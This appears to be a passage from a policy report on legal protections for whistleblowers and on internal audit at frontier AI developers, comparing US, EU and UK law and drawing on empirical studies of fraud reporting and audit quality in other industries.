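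The protection was narrower in practice than its sponsors had intended. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The ruling could help an evaluator's staff if the developer is a public company and their report concerns fraud.

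The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to private companies, since they too can mislead investors. It offers double back pay and lets whistleblowers go directly to federal court. However, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it doesn't cover an employee who is fired after telling only her manager about a securities violation.

A whistleblower with an AI safety concern would have to connect the danger to something the company told investors. If the company's share prospectus said that it never releases models capable of helping to attack hospitals, the engineer could report a misleading statement. In the example, the prospectus said nothing like that, so neither statute protects her. After the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, lawyers for OpenAI staff wrote to the SEC, claiming that the agreements broke its rule against contracts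 that hinder reports to it. That rule protects employees' ability to report to the SEC, but it does not make the SEC responsible for AI safety.

The engineer also can't be sure that federal trade-secret law protects her if she sends the confidential test results to an authority. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and she doesn't suspect one.

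### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to violations of that act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower.

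Under the directive, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and concerns a breach. They can report inside the organisation or go straight to an authority. They can also go public if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the breach may cause imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves it had another good reason for its action. This presumption has no 90-day limit like the one Gitau and colleagues propose for the United States. National law sets the compensation, and contracts can't waive the directive's protections.

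Like California's section 1102.5, the directive covers breaches of law, but European law prohibits a wider range of dangerous conduct. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. If the developer offers the hospital-hacking model in Europe with safeguards that its staff expect to fail, the engineer could reasonably suspect a breach of that duty. The directive also defines a breach to include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, so she could argue that there was a breach even if the company had technically complied.

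Her protection would also depend on where she works. The directive takes effect through the laws of member states, and an engineer employed in California would struggle to use those laws against her employer. If she did the same job in the company's Dublin office, Irish law would protect her.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, eight months before Article 87 applied. People with a professional connection to a model provider can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. A person in San Francisco can use the tool too, but reporting through it doesn't give them a remedy in an American court.

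In the United Kingdom, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law. A British engineer could therefore tell her manager about the hospital risk. She could also tell a body on an official list if the matter fell within its remit, but Britain has no general AI regulator to list. Disclosures to anyone else must meet stricter conditions, including being reasonable in the circumstances. An employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation.

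### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) as S.1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R.3460, in the House. The Senate bill has three sections, and the first only gives its name.

Section 2 of the bill defines a covered individual as a current or former employee or independent contractor. An employer is anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so the bill covers a hospital that uses AI as well as the company that built the model. It does not cover outside evaluators who test a model without payment.

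Covered individuals can report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", which is any failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or otherwise. The bill sets no minimum level of seriousness, so an employee who reports a weak password on a server that holds model weights has a straightforward case for protection.

An "AI violation" can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second ground would cover the engineer's report if the danger was specific enough. Bullock and Arnold expect that reports about highly speculative future harms would not qualify.

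The condition that the company failed to respond appropriately is a little less demanding than Gitau and colleagues suggest. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be a violation, so the engineer would need two reasonable beliefs but would not have to prove either. The condition does create a timing problem, because the company may not yet have had a chance to respond when she first speaks to her manager, and its lawyers could argue that there was no failure for her to report.

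Section 3(a) of the bill forbids an employer to dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist, harass or otherwise discriminate against someone for a protected report. The report can go to a supervisor, to a colleague who the person reasonably believes can deal with the misconduct, to the Attorney General, to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or to Congress. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

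This protection applies only to a "lawful act". The bill contains no rule about trade secrets, so an employer might argue that sending confidential test results to an agency was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The engineer could reply that the bill plainly expects people to report dangers, and that they can hardly do so without describing them. A court would have to decide. Congress could avoid the dispute by extending trade-secret immunity to reports of danger.

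Under Section 3(b), a whistleblower would enforce these rights by first complaining to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could seek a jury trial in federal court. The complaint would follow the rules of an existing law for airline workers, including its burden of proof, which is the same as California's.

The time limits for suing are confusing. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing a lawsuit within six years of the retaliation or three years of discovering the relevant facts, whichever is later, up to a maximum of ten years. But the bill forbids a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after discovery, and does not include the words "whichever is later". Suppose a company dismisses the engineer on 1 March 2027 and she knows why the same day. She would have until March 2030 to sue on a literal reading,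 or until March 2033 on Gitau and colleagues' reading. One good argument for their reading is that the ten-year maximum would have no purpose if no lawsuit could survive beyond six years.

A much shorter deadline may matter more. The airline law gives workers 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and the bill adopts that law's procedures without setting a different limit. A whistleblower must complain to the department before going to court, so the engineer would apparently have to file by 30 May 2027. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year filing period, which could mislead readers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses the same airline procedures but sets its own 180-day deadline, and the sponsors could add a similar line to the bill.

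A successful whistleblower would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation including legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. The bill provides no rewards or fines. Section 3(c) would prevent employers from removing any of these rights by contract, including through a contract that requires arbitration before the person can seek relief.

The bill does not mention anonymous channels or require companies to investigate anything. Bullock and Arnold count this as an advantage, because a company can comply just by not retaliating. Under the bill, the engineer's manager could lawfully ignore her.

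### The amendments proposed in July 2026

The amendments that Gitau and colleagues published on 15 July 2026 are researchers' suggestions, not amendments filed in Congress. Besides the changes to remedies and coverage described above, they would protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. Without that change, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law alone. The bill might still cover the report if the breach involved a substantial danger, but it often would not cover a report of a false statement in a safety framework.

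They would also protect an employee who refuses an order that she reasonably believes is illegal, and anyone who lawfully helps someone else make a report. If the engineer asked a friend at the company to explain the test results before she wrote to an authority, the current text might not protect the friend.

Individuals who retaliate would face civil fines of up to $10,000. Deliberate retaliation would carry a prison sentence of up to a year, or up to five years in aggravated cases. One aggravating circumstance is that the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill exists largely to protect people who report such dangers, most cases of deliberate retaliation could easily count as aggravated.

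### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting, Legal 500 reported. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking a series of such requests in the last week before the election campaign. Grassley's attempt failed, and Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November.

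Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers after winning the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democratic control need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, but such a bill will have to compete for time with much larger AI bills.

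### Where the engineer's protection ends

The table shows how each law applies to the engineer's three reports, treating the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as if Congress had passed it. The entries for the European laws assume she works in Dublin or London.

| Law | Her manager | A government authority | An outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No, because the release is lawful | No, for the same reason | No |
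| California, SB 53 | No, because she is not a covered employee | No, for the same reason | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No, because nobody deceived investors | No, for the same reason | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Generally no |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Only if a listed body covers the risk, or under stricter conditions | Possibly, under stricter conditions |
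| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, on the same condition | No |

Protection is weakest when the engineer reports to an evaluator, who may be the person best able to judge whether she is right. Lawmakers usually protect reports to people with the power to act, such as managers and regulators, and an evaluator has no such power. Under the EU directive, a company can hire an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel, and a report to that organisation would count as internal. A report to any other evaluator falls outside the categories the directive protects, which are internal reports, reports to an authority and public disclosures. If the danger is imminent, the engineer in Dublin may therefore have more protection when she tells a newspaper than when she privately asks an evaluator to check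 her work.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

The engineer could reduce her risk by consulting a lawyer first and asking an authority to bring in the evaluator. But the authority may be slow, and in the United States even that report is protected only if she suspects that someone has broken a law. Congress could add evaluators that have a confidentiality agreement with the developer to the list of protected recipients. The developer would then have little reason to fear a leak, since it would already have trusted the evaluator with its models.

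### Rival federal bills and state law

S.1792 does not mention state law, so California's protections would remain in effect alongside it. Other proposals in Congress would override some state AI laws, which could affect whistleblowers even where the proposals barely mention them.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have left general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights in place. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

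For whistleblowers, the effect would depend on what replaced those laws. Section 1102.5 is a general employment law and would probably survive. It also protects reports of federal violations, so it would cover a Californian engineer who reported a breach of the new federal duties. But SB 53 is the source of the protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. If Congress overrode all of SB 53 and offered no equivalent, a safety tester would lose that protection. Passing S.1792 at the same time would avoid that loss and extend protection to the engineer as well.

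Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November 2026. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes the outline as a federal minimum that would generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective. Under that approach, California could probably keep its whistleblower rules. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

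Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care, and send government auditors to test their products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, says that part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A federal duty of reasonable care would let the engineer argue that releasing the model with weak safeguards was unlawful, and section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed this.

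Anthropic used similar reasoning in its July 2025 proposal for federal transparency rules. The proposal suggested making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would apply to people who reported the lie. This would be a simple way to extend protection without a new whistleblower statute, but it would not protect the engineer, whose company has told the truth.

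### Legal duties to audit

There is much less law on auditing at AI developers than on whistleblowing. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which they may outsource, and gives newly listed companies a year to set one up. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are listed, has no such rule. The New York rule concerns risk management in general, so a company could meet it with auditors who never look at model safety.

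The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, comes closest to providing for the kind of internal audit that Schuett proposes. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, signatories assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. This structure closely follows the Three Lines Model. The executive in charge of monitoring risk must not also run research or product development.

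Assurance goes to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitable independent body. Under the Code, the person responsible for it might be a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, where appropriate, by outsiders. The Code does not specify how often the auditors should report, which standards they should use, or who may dismiss them. A developer with a large independent audit team could satisfy the commitment, but one with two people and a board subcommittee could probably argue that it had too.

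Commitment 8 also deals with whistleblowing, as part of what the Code calls a healthy risk culture. Signatories should tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and should not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. This commitment doesn't depend on a breach of law, so it covers the engineer who reports a lawful danger better than the directive does. But signatories make it to the regulator, and it gives her no clear right to sue.

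In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and what internal governance practices ensure that it carries out the framework. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its assessments.

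The FRONTIER Act would go further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the extent of the required audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers' practices and their responses to the risks they detect. Licensing would let the government exclude unqualified or compromised auditors, which it cannot do under the White House accord. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a serious audit finding could lead to action even if the company's board ignored it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement.

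Until Congress acts, SB 53 can indirectly make internal audits binding. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise in that framework to audit every major release becomes a legal duty. An audit report that staff skipped a required test is then evidence that the company broke state law, so its lawyers may press the auditors to write less down or to send them drafts first.

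An internal auditor in that position has better legal protection than the engineer. Someone whose job is to assess how the company manages catastrophic risk is probably a covered employee under SB 53, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the skipped test. An auditor from an outside firm who finds the same gap is not the developer's employee, so if the developer ended the firm's contract, the auditor would have no claim against the developer under SB 53.

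## Studies of both mechanisms in other industries

Frontier AI developers have used internal audit too little for anyone to measure its effects, and too few of their employees have blown the whistle for statistical analysis. The best measurements come from finance and from companies that sell to governments, where researchers can count frauds, fines and lawsuits.

### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, because law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, and excluded those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the problem. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, although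 the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower.

In 64 of the cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and external auditors 10.5%. The SEC accounted for only 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain the employees' share by noting that employees may come across a fraud in the course of their work, without having to search for it as an investor would.

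After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the share of frauds uncovered by external auditors rose from 6% to 24%. A new standard had given auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, although the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, may also have frightened the rest of the profession. The researchers detected no effect from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers. This is little evidence about the effect of a law that employees can rely on, because the act was in force for only about the last two years of the sample and the Department of Labor dismissed most of the early complaints.

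External auditors also had a reason to keep quiet. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors at companies where someone else exposed it. Management chose the auditors for most of this period. A frontier developer would recreate that arrangement if it let its chief executive appoint the chief audit executive.

The sample's main weakness is that it contains only frauds that became public. If internal auditors stopped a fraud in its first month, no shareholder sued, so the case never entered the data. An employee may also have secretly tipped off the journalist or short seller who got credit for exposing a fraud.

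The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects fraud cases from its members, including many thefts too small to make the news. In its 2024 report, which covered 1,921 cases, 43% were discovered through a tip and 14% through internal audit. More than half of the tips came from employees. These figures leave out frauds that nobody investigated, and they don't measure how much fraud is deterred by the prospect of an audit.

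### Audit quality and misconduct

To look for that deterrent effect, a researcher has to compare companies with better and worse auditors. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct*, did this with confidential survey answers that chief audit executives had given to the IIA. He had 1,398 yearly observations of 617 American companies from 2000 to 2009. Each audit team got a score from zero to six, with one point for each of the following:

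- more experience than the median team
- more professional certifications than the median team
- more training than the median team
- a budget above the industry average, relative to sales
- a reporting line to the board's audit committee
- auditors who were not simply passing through on their way to management jobs

Ege then checked whether the government had accused the company's executives of fraud, bribery or other intentional misconduct, or whether the company had settled a shareholder lawsuit. At least one of these applied in 9.9% of the yearly observations. A company with a score one standard deviation (about 1.3 points) above average was 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, a reduction of about a quarter. Even if better auditors caused the whole reduction, most of the misconduct would remain.

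Good internal auditors may not have caused the lower rate of misconduct. A conscientious board might hire both good auditors and honest executives, and the company would then have less misconduct whatever the auditors did. Ege adjusts for the independence of the board, the accounting expertise of the audit committee and other signs of good governance, but nobody can measure conscientiousness directly. He also looked for an instrument, a factor that could affect misconduct only by changing audit quality. When he used the audit quality of other companies in the same industry, the link with misconduct disappeared. His other candidate, the company's stock exchange, did not predict audit quality. He reports both failures and asks readers to bear them in mind.

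He also has some evidence from what companies did after a scandal. They hired more experienced and better certified auditors than similar companies that had no scandal. Their boards may have believed that good auditors prevent misconduct, or wanted to look as if they were doing something. Some had little choice. Amgen, a drug company, agreed to set up an audit programme as part of a deal with the government after marketing two drugs illegally.

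Ege found that misconduct was rarer at companies with more competent auditors but not at companies with more objective ones. It would be a mistake for a frontier developer to conclude that it can hire excellent specialists and worry less about whom they report to. About 87% of the audit teams in the sample already reported to the audit committee, so there were few others to compare them with, and a reporting line can exist only on paper. Ege quotes an audit committee member whose head of audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair but in reality to the chief executive. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) emphasises the joint importance of independence and competence, but Ege looked for such an interaction and did not find one.

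In an experiment by Norman and colleagues, described by Ege, internal auditors played down the risk of management fraud more when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. They feared that the committee would overreact and that managers would then take revenge. Giving auditors access to the board, as is usually advised, may therefore make their reports less candid if executives still control the auditors' pay and careers.

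*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009) used data from the same IIA survey to study milder manipulation than fraud. Accountants have to estimate some income and costs before any cash changes hands, and managers can skew these estimates to make profits look better or worse. As Ege summarises the results, companies with better internal auditors were less prone to exaggerate losses in a bad year, which makes later years look better. But the study found no link between audit quality and estimates that inflated profits, the manipulation investors usually fear. Because companies volunteer for the IIA's survey, both studies may miss those with the weakest auditors.

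*Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found more unusual accounting estimates at Malaysian companies with better internal audit, the opposite of what its authors expected. One possible explanation is that companies with messy accounts invest in better auditors. The same could happen at AI developers, since a company that knows its safety practices are poor has the most reason to build an audit team.

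Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides who faces an auditor. Schneider and Wilner gave 264 participants cases in which they could misstate a company's results, with internal auditors, external auditors or neither. According to Ege, the presence of internal auditors deterred people only if the sum was large, the misstatement overstated assets, the accounting rule was unambiguous, and the manager had relatively little to gain. An earlier experiment by Uecker and colleagues tested whether managers were less likely to commit fraud if they thought the auditors were aggressive, and found no effect. Neither result is encouraging for frontier AI, where the rules are often vague and managers have a lot to gain from a release.

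### What a busy reporting channel means

Suppose company A has 40 serious problems and its employees report four of them, while company B has 10 and its employees report eight. A director who compared only the number of reports would wrongly conclude that B had more problems.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of internal reporting systems. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines, the opposite of what we would expect if reports mainly reflected wrongdoing.

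*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of the study. A one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Employees at companies that used their systems more were no more likely to go to a regulator. Among the larger companies, those with weaker governance tended to use their systems less.

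This is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevented lawsuits, because managers who encourage complaints may also treat staff and customers better in other ways. Stubben and Welch also could not read the text of the reports, so they could not check whether a particular warning changed a decision.

About 55% of the reports concerned personnel issues such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1% concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7% concerned accounting, even though Congress had required these systems in order to catch accounting problems. A developer's channel could also receive hundreds of complaints a year and none about its models. Its board should ask for reports about model safety separately, because the total may only show that staff trust the company with personnel complaints.

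A reporting channel may also do harm if the people it catches face no serious consequences. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory test of channels under mild and hesitant punishment, which it considers the usual case in organisations. It also warns that a channel can create a false impression that the company follows the rules.

### After someone speaks up

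Using government records, Wilde (2017) found in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* that after an employee reported a company, its misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell compared with similar companies. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the sample consisted of 317 listed companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010.

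The sample therefore leaves out every whistleblower who suffered no retaliation or never complained about it. Part of the improvement might also have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company's conduct is at its worst, and the years after an unusually bad one tend to be better. The comparison companies control for this only to the extent that they were having an equally bad year.

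Whistleblowers may also strengthen enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018) links their involvement to higher fines and longer prison sentences for guilty executives. Here, too, the cause is uncertain, because employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds.

A leak can change the behaviour of companies it doesn't mention. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017) examines the first leak of customer data from a bank in a tax haven. After the leak, depositors suddenly withdrew money from tax havens, and banks known to assist tax evaders lost market value. The most heavily involved banks lost the most, and banks with no known ties to tax evasion lost nothing. This pattern is hard to explain by a general fall in bank shares, so it is some of the clearest evidence of deterrence. But tax evaders had a definite reason to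 fear leaks, since the authorities could use a leaked name to prosecute them.

### What rewards do, and what reporting costs

Researchers have studied rewards more convincingly than any other part of whistleblower policy. Under the False Claims Act, a private citizen can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and only 14% in other industries. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways besides rewards.

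Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals-court rulings made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers, but each ruling applied only in one part of the country. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) uses more than 5,000 lawsuits to compare courts before and after a ruling with courts the ruling did not affect.

Courts covered by a ruling received 6.9% more lawsuits. Government investigations of the allegations took 36.5% longer, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. The study interprets the longer investigations as a sign that the new information was worth pursuing. Investigations might also take longer because prosecutors were overworked, but a flood of worthless claims would have lowered the share of settlements. Companies usually fear that rewards will make whistleblowers less likely to tell their employer first, but this did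 not happen.

In these cases, more than a third of the employees said that the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Companies usually ignored their internal complaints, and opened an internal investigation in just 6% of cases. These figures come from people who sued, so they exclude employees whose company listened and fixed the problem.

Dey and colleagues found smaller long-term losses than earlier work had suggested. They compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was as much as 8.6%, or $6,500, lower, but the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 21 years of losses at that rate. However, the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of actual pay, so someone whose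 salary halved but who kept the house would appear to have lost little or nothing.

Laboratory experiments can separate money from other motives. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested how rewards and being judged by others affect whistleblowing. The 2017 version of the paper reported that rewards substantially increased whistleblowing. Public scrutiny encouraged people to report when the public could see the fraud's harm, but discouraged them when the harm was invisible. The danger from an AI model is usually invisible until something goes wrong, so an engineer who expects publicity may be less willing to report it. However, laboratory participants don't risk their careers, and may respond to small rewards that a real employee would ignore.

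Money can also discourage people from reporting. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He chose at random who would be paid for reporting an absence and who would believe that the report had consequences. Payment could backfire because people disliked being paid to harm others. The lawsuits may have given the opposite result because they involved reporting an employer for defrauding the government, rather than a colleague for skipping work. An AI safety employee might face either situation, since a report could be about a company's decision or a teammate's shortcut.

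### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had an internal audit department and an ethics line, but for years some of its employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They did so because the bank set sales targets for its branches that many employees could not meet honestly. In September 2016 two federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million. By then the bank had identified about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised, and it had dismissed some 5,300 employees over five years.

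Employees had reported the problem. In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reviewed its own performance. It found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives, and it criticised their failure to follow up. Anyone who treated that number as a count of problems would have been alarmed. Reports help only if someone acts on them, so the finding that heavy use of reporting channels is a good sign holds on average but not in every case.

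The bank dismissed at least one employee who had used the ethics line, a manager in Los Angeles who had reported suspected fraud to it and to his superiors. In 2017 the Department of Labor concluded that his reports had contributed to his dismissal in 2010, and it ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million. The order came after the scandal had ended, so it could not have encouraged his colleagues to speak up while it was going on.

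A 2017 investigation for the bank's independent directors found that the auditors had also looked at the problem and had generally judged the controls on sales misconduct to be effective. Those controls were meant to detect, investigate and deal with individual offenders, and they caught thousands of people. But the auditors did not try to establish why so many employees were breaking the rules, even though the sales targets were an obvious possible cause.

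An AI developer's auditors could easily do the same. Suppose users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards and the security team blocks each method within a day. Auditors who test the response time would give the team a good rating every quarter. They would miss that the company keeps releasing models with unfinished safeguards because its launch dates leave too little time.

In January 2020 the OCC brought charges against several former executives, including David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who had overseen audits of the branch business. It accused the two men of failing in their duty to identify the sales misconduct and report it to the board. Both contested the charges at a long hearing. In January 2025 the OCC ordered Julian to pay $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Federal appeals courts can review such orders.

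The case shows that a supervisor can hold auditors personally responsible for what they fail to report. That gives auditors a reason to resist pressure from executives. Auditors at an AI developer would lack this reason because no agency supervises them in this way. Personal responsibility could also make auditors so defensive that they report every minor fault, which would make the important ones harder to notice. In any case, the OCC issued its order more than eight years after the scandal became public.

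### What carries over to AI developers

The finding most likely to hold at AI developers is that employees learn of problems before outsiders do. An engineer who sees a failed test is in much the same position as an accountant who sees a false invoice. Retaliation is probably a risk there too, since managers in any industry may want to get rid of someone who threatens a profitable product. The lesson from Ege's study that auditors need to understand their subject probably also applies, but the certifications he counted are mostly in accounting and fraud and would be a poor measure of someone's ability to assess a model.

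Much of the rest depends on features of financial fraud that AI risk often lacks. Fraud has a legal definition, and it leaves records that an auditor can compare with a bank statement or a customer's account. Some problems at AI developers are similar, such as a company claiming to have run a test that it did not run. But many of the dangers come from lawful conduct, and how serious they are is a matter of judgement.

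Researchers also know how most financial cases turned out, whereas events may never show that a warning about AI was correct. Suppose that auditors object to 20 releases, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If the company ignores them every time, the chance that nothing happens is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. In about two out of three such companies, the auditors would appear to have raised 20 false alarms even though they were right about the risk. Executives could cite that record to justify cutting the audit budget.

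The evidence on rewards applies least well to AI developers, because the government usually has no money to recover and share when the risk was lawful. The sums also differ. Based on self-reported pay, an 8.6% income loss would cost the median engineer at Anthropic about $48,000 a year, so a $140,000 reward would cover the loss for less than three years. Longer investigations are a good sign in a fraud case, but they would not help an employee worried about a release next week.

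Researchers also won't be able to repeat these studies on AI developers soon. Ege had 138 yearly observations with misconduct, drawn from hundreds of companies. Six frontier developers observed for ten years would provide 60 observations, about six of them with misconduct if the rate were the same. That is too few to separate the effect of good auditors from everything else that differs between the companies. Researchers could learn more from smaller, more frequent events. For example, they could plant a known gap in the test records, with the board's permission, and see whether the auditors find it, or measure how often a safety report leads to a change before the model is released.

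## What AI companies have published and what surveys found

Because there are so few frontier developers to compare, most of the evidence about them comes from their own documents and from surveys. OpenAI became the first to publish its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Five months earlier, it had faced a public dispute over exit agreements under which departing employees would lose their equity unless they promised not to criticise the company. Companies have published much less about internal audit.

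### The campaign for published policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, aimed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. In a press release, AIWI (2025) listed all of them except OpenAI as having published no whistleblowing policy.

AIWI asks for two levels of transparency above a minimum that it calls Level 0. All six companies met Level 0, which requires disclosing little more than the existence of a policy, a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate. Only OpenAI met Level 1, which requires publishing the policy itself, including who can use it, who investigates, how long investigations take and how to appeal. None met Level 2, which requires publishing evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the share of reports that are anonymous, or surveys of whether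 staff understand and trust it.

The ratings measure only openness, so a company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures showing that it often punishes whistleblowers. AIWI also applies Level 1 loosely. The level's definition calls for a clear statement that the policy gives staff enforceable rights, but OpenAI got a "Yes" without making one.

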